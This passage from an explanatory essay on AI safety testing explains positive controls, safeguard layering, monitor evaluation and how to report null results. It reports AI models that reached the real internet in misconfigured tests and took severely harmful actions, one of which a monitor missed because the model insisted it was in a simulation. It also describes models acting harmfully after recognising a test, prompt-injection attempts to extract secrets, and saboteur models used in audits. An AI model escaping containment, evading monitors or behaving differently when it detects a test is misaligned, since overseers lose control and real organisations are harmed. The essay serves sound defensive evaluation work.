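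Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. The new search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known incidents was a positive control, and a better one than in the first review because they were now among many more transcripts. It still applies only to incidents that leave the kind of sign the initial scan looked for.

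Outsiders have less evidence. Irregular wrote that there were "no active issues today" while its audit was still under way. In The Record, a cybersecurity news site, a critic named Woodward objected that "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader." Irregular could have made a narrower claim that readers could assess, such as that on a given date a probe from each listed machine failed to connect, then connected once the block was turned off.

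### When the two runs differ in more than the safeguard

A control can mislead even about the route it tests. If the tester builds the unsafe copy on a newer machine, the script may work there but crash on the older machine that runs the configuration under test.

The tester can fix this by turning the rule back on in the copy and running the script a third time. If the script now fails, the rule stops it on the copy's newer machine, because nothing else changed between the second and third runs. To apply this result to the configuration under test, the tester should build it and the copy from the same saved system image, or compare them setting by setting and account for every difference.

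Turning the rule back on doesn't help if doing so also changes other settings, as loading a different network profile did in the earlier firewall example. The tester has to edit only that rule, by hand.

### When the configuration changes after the control

Engineers call gradual, unplanned change in a system's settings configuration drift. A single update can make a passed control out of date.

Sometimes the change happens outside the system. One of Irregular's exercises used a fictional company name that turned out to match a real domain. Irregular had checked the name beforehand but missed the domain, which was not widely known. Even a perfect check would have gone out of date if someone had later registered a matching domain. Irregular now says evaluators should review and revalidate an environment before each run.

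A check before each run takes little effort, but the run may be long enough for conditions to change after the check. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Raftari therefore wants evaluators to verify connectivity during every run as well, and OpenAI is adding automated probers that regularly test whether its safeguards still work.

A probe that runs too rarely can miss a short fault. If a fault opens the connection for one minute at a random time, a probe that tries every ten minutes has a 10% chance of detecting it. One that tries every 30 seconds will detect it every time, provided the probe works. The probe can also break during the test, so it should regularly send a message to a permitted listener too. If those messages stop, silence at the forbidden listener is no longer evidence that the connection is blocked.

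The SC Media commentary recommends that evaluators keep a dated record of each run's software version, network policy, targets and model safeguards. If someone discovers drift three months later, the evaluator can then work out which runs it affected instead of doubting every null result from that period.

### When safeguards hide each other's failures

Suppose the company's firewall rule has never worked, but the office router blocks the same traffic. The script fails with both in place. The tester then switches both off for the unsafe run, the script connects, and the control passes. The company now believes it has two layers of protection, but only the router is blocking the traffic.

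To find the broken layer, the tester needs to run the test with each safeguard on by itself. With only the firewall rule on, the script gets out, which shows that the rule is broken. Testing every combination soon becomes a lot of work, since five safeguards have 32. Testing each one alone, along with all on and all off, takes only seven runs. These runs don't show how the safeguards work in groups of two, three or four, so a company that intends to switch one off for maintenance should also test the remaining four together.

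Anthropic's tests of its monitors on the recorded incidents show why it is useful to report each monitor's results separately. Its live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers from its product Claude Code would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led them to classify the incident as posing no risk to anyone. A single test of all the monitors together would have recorded the behaviour as caught and hidden that weakness.

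Safeguards that work separately can still fail together. If two layers each fail 5% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 0.25% of the time. But if both depend on the same administrator password, and an attacker has a 2% chance of stealing it, the chance that both fail is at least 2%, or at least eight times as high. Raftari makes the general point that layers which share a service or credential add little protection. The tester can check for this in the unsafe copy by disabling the shared part, or giving the attacker the shared password, and seeing how many layers fail.

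### When the unsafe run is too dangerous

Some unsafe configurations are too dangerous to run on purpose. The misconfigured exercises were in effect an accidental run of one, with capable models, no filters and an open connection. They showed what such a setup can do, but they harmed real organisations, so nobody could responsibly repeat them as a control.

A harmless stand-in, such as a connection to the tester's own listener, is often enough for a positive control. It shows that the path is open, but not what a model would do with it.

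Testers can use simulated targets. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 80% result acts as a positive control. Mythos 5 had taken such an action on the real internet, and the simulation reproduced it, so a low score for another model can't just mean that the simulation never provokes the behaviour.

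The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. Recognising the test may have raised or lowered the 30% figure. Anthropic is cautious about how far the results apply to the real world, which seems right. The comparison between models is stronger evidence than either percentage alone.

As another substitute, Anthropic could run its monitors on transcripts of the real incidents without putting anyone at further risk. This is a good test of whether a monitor recognises the behaviour, but it doesn't show what the model would have tried next if a monitor had blocked it. Developers who design a monitor after studying an incident should also expect the monitor to catch that incident.

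If the tester cannot run the whole attack realistically, they can check each step separately. For example, one check might show that a program in the sandbox can send a file to a dummy server, another that the server logs the file, and a third that the detector raises an alarm when it reads a log with a forbidden file in it. All three can pass even though the complete test would fail, for instance because the tester typed the log for the third check by hand and the real server uses a different format. Feeding the real output of each check into the next one removes that risk. The tester still has to assume that the dangerous version would behave like the harmless one at every step, and a null result from the complete system is weaker evidence the more the two versions differ.

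## How to report controls and what to do when one fails

Most people who rely on a security test never see it run. A control can only increase their confidence in a null result if the report describes it. To judge the result for themselves, they need to know:

- exactly how the arms differed, down to the one firewall rule that changed
- how many runs each arm had and how many ended in an escape, separately for each attack
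- which runs measured nothing, and why
- what rule the detector used to decide that a run was an escape
- when each run took place and which software versions it used
- what evidence shows that the safeguard was on during the runs that needed it on, and off during the others.

Totals can hide which attacks worked. In Singh and Srinivasa's first set of tests, the seven attack runs that caused harm without any defences came from only four of the seven scenarios. Each scenario had two runs, so all six runs in the other three scenarios failed even without defences. The sandbox's clean results in those three scenarios are therefore little evidence that it prevented harm, but a reader who saw only the totals couldn't tell which results to ignore.

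The detector's rule matters because two rules can give opposite verdicts on the same run. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) describes tests of AI agents in which the original scoring rule decided whether an attack had occurred partly by which arm the run belonged to. The count of attacks could be corrected only because the records had been saved. A second reading of them changed 58 verdicts from attack or attempted attack to authorised, harmless work, leaving three confirmed transfers of protected data and one separate hijack attempt.

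*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) lists mistakes that each produced a false result at least once during its tests of command-line AI agents. One tool printed "deleted" for a command that the agent program had refused to run, so a detector that read only the printed output would have been wrong. In another test, all three programs looked safe because they ignored a forged record, but the record was in the wrong format. All three loaded it once the researchers corrected the format.

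### Counting the runs that measured nothing

Suppose a tester confirms that 100 prompt-injection attacks work against an AI agent, then sends them again with a new defence switched on. The server rejects 30 of the requests before they reach the model, as happened with some models in Agent Security Bench. None of the other 70 succeeds.

The tester could record the 30 runs as fails, but a fail can count against the attack or against the defence. They could instead give the 30 runs a third verdict, such as "inconclusive", or void and repeat them until there are 100 valid runs.

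| Rule for the 30 rejected requests | Attack success rate | Runs that tested the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fail for the attack | 0 of 100 (0%) | 70 |
| Fail for the defence | 30 of 100 (30%) | 70 |
| Third verdict | 0 of 70 (0%), plus 30 inconclusive | 70 |
| Void and repeat | 0 of 100 (0%), if no repeat succeeds | 100 |

Three of the four rules give 0%, but that figure is stronger evidence with 100 valid runs than with 70. With no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is 3.0% after 100 valid runs and 4.2% after 70. A tester who counts the 30 rejected requests as failed attacks will report the 3.0% limit with only 70 valid runs. The 4.2% limit also assumes that the rejected attacks were like the others. If the server rejected the longest and most elaborate ones, all 30 might have succeeded if accepted.

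Counting a rejection as a failed attack makes sense when the claim is about a whole service, such as "someone who sends these 100 messages to our agent gets nothing". If the server rejected 30 of those messages in the test, the claim holds only if the live service would reject the same 30. The claim also needs a check on ordinary requests, because a server that rejects 30% of attacks may also reject 30% of ordinary requests.

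Counting a failed control against the defence suits a benchmark such as *Doc2Harness*, which grades how well someone has built a product. A cautious buyer might use the same rule and refuse any product that can't complete its tests. But it would be wrong to tell that buyer that 30% of attacks succeed.

A third verdict suits a claim about what the defence does to attacks that reach it. It is also the best default, because readers with all the counts can calculate the other rates. The report still has to state the denominator, since papers use different ones. *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* leaves inconclusive tests out of its scores. It counts a mixed result as half a pass, so two passes and one mixed result score 83.3%, however many other tests were inconclusive. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) keeps every case in the denominator and counts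 a case as prevented only if a valid observation shows no forbidden effect. For the 100 runs above, the first method gives a prevention rate of 100% and the second gives 70%.

Voiding is appropriate when a fault is unrelated to the attack or the defence, such as a power cut. It doesn't help if the defence causes the rejections, because the repeats will fail in the same way. If the tester replaces the rejected attacks with others that get through, the final 100 will leave out the kind of request that the defence can't handle.

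Voiding also lets the tester discard unwelcome results. To prevent this, the tester should decide beforehand which faults void a run, apply the same rule in every arm and keep the logs of voided runs. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes an experiment in which every attempt was recorded in a journal before it finished. This is a useful extra precaution because the journal still shows that an attempt took place if its result later goes missing.

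A fault should never void a real escape. If the listener logs the script's code word and then crashes, the script still got out.

### When the control itself fails

A rejected request spoils one run, but a failed positive control makes every null result that depended on it inconclusive, even if each run seemed to finish normally. *HarnessSafe*, by Zhang and colleagues, is similarly strict about unverified runs.

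After finding and repairing the fault, the tester needs to rerun both arms. If only the control were repeated, the report would combine a success from the repaired script with null results from the broken one.

A control can be useful even if it succeeds only some of the time. An attack that depends on timing might succeed in 12 of 20 unsafe runs, which still shows that the test can detect it. The tester should choose the minimum number of successes beforehand and report "12 of 20" instead of "passed", so that readers can estimate the test's sensitivity.

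If a test had no positive control, the report should state this. For example, *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) presents a tool that grades whether the records of an AI safety test are good enough to support a decision. No set of records earned the top grade, and the paper states that the demonstration therefore has no positive control for that grade. Readers can then see that the tool hasn't yet been shown to give the top grade to records that deserve it.

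### Evidence for a containment claim

*AI Sandboxes*, the measurement framework that requires a record of the safeguard being active during the run, also states that a containment claim should name the sandbox, the assumptions behind it, the method of measurement and the scenarios that the testers actually ran. For protection against escapes, the supporting records include the exact software image, the security rules in force and a diagram of the network. Testers should also keep rejected runs, because a report that leaves out failed scenarios can give a false impression of what the test covered, even if every record in it is authentic.

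The framework grades each kind of evidence as absent, weak, moderate or strong. A claim's grade can't be higher than that of the weakest kind of evidence it needs. In one example, an AI agent completes many tasks with simulated tools, and the testers have full logs and can repeat the runs. Both count as strong evidence. But if nobody has shown that the permission checks would contain the agent on real accounts, the claim that it is safe on real accounts is graded absent, and more simulated runs won't raise that grade.

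This rule is useful for null results because it stops a tester from making up for a missing control with more runs or better logs. Its weakness is that deciding which kinds of evidence a claim needs still takes judgement, even though the framework bases that choice on the possible harms and attacks and forbids leaving out a kind of evidence just because its grade is inconvenient. The grades are also not probabilities of safety.

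In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) apply similar conditions to services that attack AI agents automatically, using 46 attack scenarios built around 10 existing applications. They don't accept a timeout or an undelivered attack as evidence that the agent resisted, and their software records these separately from completed runs. The detector reads the application's records through access that the attacker doesn't have, and compares them with the state before the attack so that old data can't count as a leak. If a completed run shows no violation, they conclude only that the service didn't demonstrate that attack under those conditions.

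One of Zhou and colleagues' two case studies shows how much a careful report can establish without a positive control. An attack service called Promptfoo posed as a colleague and sent a coding agent ten messages to get it to reveal a secret key. The agent refused, and the detector found no secret values in its ten replies. The messages clearly arrived and the agent was active, since it used the key in a login test at the attacker's request. But Zhou and colleagues describe only one run, with no comparison run without the agent's instructions to keep credentials secret, so the result doesn't show whether those instructions made any difference.

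In the other case study, Promptfoo got confidential figures out of an agent in only five messages. This shows that the service can succeed, but the application and model were different, so this result is a poor control for the first case.

The detector's rule also affected the first result. It counted only the key's actual value as a leak, so the agent's first reply, which gave the key's length and part of a hash (a fingerprint calculated from the key), did not count. That is reasonable because part of a hash doesn't normally reveal a long random key, but readers can judge this only because the paper gives the rule.

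### Official guidance

Recent official guidance on AI evaluations covers much of the reporting list but not positive controls. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from NAAIMES, an international network whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It advises evaluators to keep full logs, record the versions of the model and the code, and state whether safeguards were on. It also advises them to start with small trial runs and label each log as a debugging run or a final one. If they find a fault, it advises them to document it and consider repeating the affected part.

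The recommendations don't include running a positive control. The closest one is to compare early results with published scores. This can reveal a badly configured model, including one with a faulty chat template like those in Agent Security Bench. The comparison works much like a positive control when the test measures ability, because the evaluator knows roughly what score to expect. It doesn't help with a new safeguard test, which has no published results to compare with.

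The omission is less surprising given the document's scope, which excludes tests of safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, the areas where null results cause the most trouble. NAAIMES also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, meaning that a result comes from what the test is meant to measure. A positive control would be good evidence of that, although the summary in the document doesn't name any method.

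In January 2026, NIST released a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists validity, transparency and reproducibility as the aims but doesn't mention controls. In separate advice on models that cheat in tests, NIST suggests reviewing transcripts, closing loopholes in tasks and standardising what agents may do. These steps mostly catch false successes, whereas a positive control catches false null results. Drug regulators' guidance, by contrast, has recommended positive controls in some trials since 2001.

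### A model report

An invented report on the blocked-connection test might read as follows.

> On 5 October 2026, between 09:00 and 10:30 UTC, the tester ran a connection script in the document converter's sandbox (image 4.2, firewall settings 118). With the rule that blocks outgoing connections on, the script reached the forbidden listener in 0 of 20 runs. In a copy of the sandbox that differed only in having the rule off, it reached the listener in 20 of 20 runs. With the rule on, it reached the permitted listener in 20 of 20 runs. In 20 runs with the rule off and no connection attempt, the forbidden listener's log stayed empty. A run counted as an escape if its random code word appeared in the forbidden listener's log within 60 seconds. The tester ran the four conditions in random order and saved the active firewall rules during every run. The firewall's count of dropped packets rose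 in all 20 runs in which the script tried to reach the forbidden listener with the rule on. In two other runs with the rule on, the sandbox failed to start, so the tester repeated both and kept the original logs. If the runs are independent, the 95% upper limit on the chance of an escape is 14% per run. The result applies to direct connections by this script to one IPv4 address. The tester did not check whether data could leave through the permitted connection.

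"No escapes were observed" would also be true of this test, but it would be just as true if the script had failed in all 20 runs with the rule off, if the sandbox had never started, or if nobody had opened the log. A tester with room for only one sentence could include the control by writing "The script reached the listener in 20 of 20 runs with the rule off and in none of 20 with it on."

### Cost and how often to repeat a control

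Each firewall control takes only seconds to run. Runs with an AI agent can be expensive, but using some of them to test an unsafe configuration usually weakens the result only slightly. If a tester has the budget for 100 runs, uses them all to test the safeguard, and sees no escapes, the 95% upper limit on the escape rate is 3.0%. Using 10 of those runs as positive controls raises the limit to only 3.3%. Even if the attack succeeds in just 30% of unsafe runs when the setup works, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the 10 controls will succeed.

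How often to repeat the control depends partly on how much work the tester is willing to lose. If a control passes on Monday and fails on Friday, all the null results in between are in doubt, because the tester may not know when the fault began.

A rough calculation can help choose the interval between controls. Suppose a control uses as many resources as 4 ordinary runs and the setup breaks about once every 2,500 runs. The table shows the overhead of each interval as a share of the ordinary runs.

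| Runs between controls | Cost of controls | Runs discarded after a failed control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.4% | About 40% |
| 100 | 4% | 4% | About 8% |
| 500 | 0.8% | 18% | About 19% |

The most efficient interval between controls is roughly the square root of the resources one control uses, measured in runs, times the average number of runs between breakdowns. Here that is √(4 × 2,500) = 100 runs. The tester will rarely know how often the setup breaks, but a rough estimate is enough. If the setup actually broke once every 10,000 runs, the best interval would only double, to 200.

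This calculation treats breakdowns as random, but many follow an update. The tester should repeat the control after any change to the sandbox, the attack script, the detector or an outside service, even if the next scheduled run isn't due.

The calculation also counts only wasted runs. Acting on a false null result can do far more harm than wasting runs, for example if the company releases the converter with a firewall rule that doesn't work. That is a good reason to run one more control after the last test and before the release.

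Some controls, such as training a model to act as a saboteur, take too many resources to repeat this often. The tester can keep the trained model and reuse it whenever the audit changes. Between those runs, a quicker check can confirm that requests reach the model and that the detector still flags a saved transcript of known sabotage. This would catch a rejected request or a broken detector within minutes, but it wouldn't show that the audit can still get a saboteur to reveal itself.
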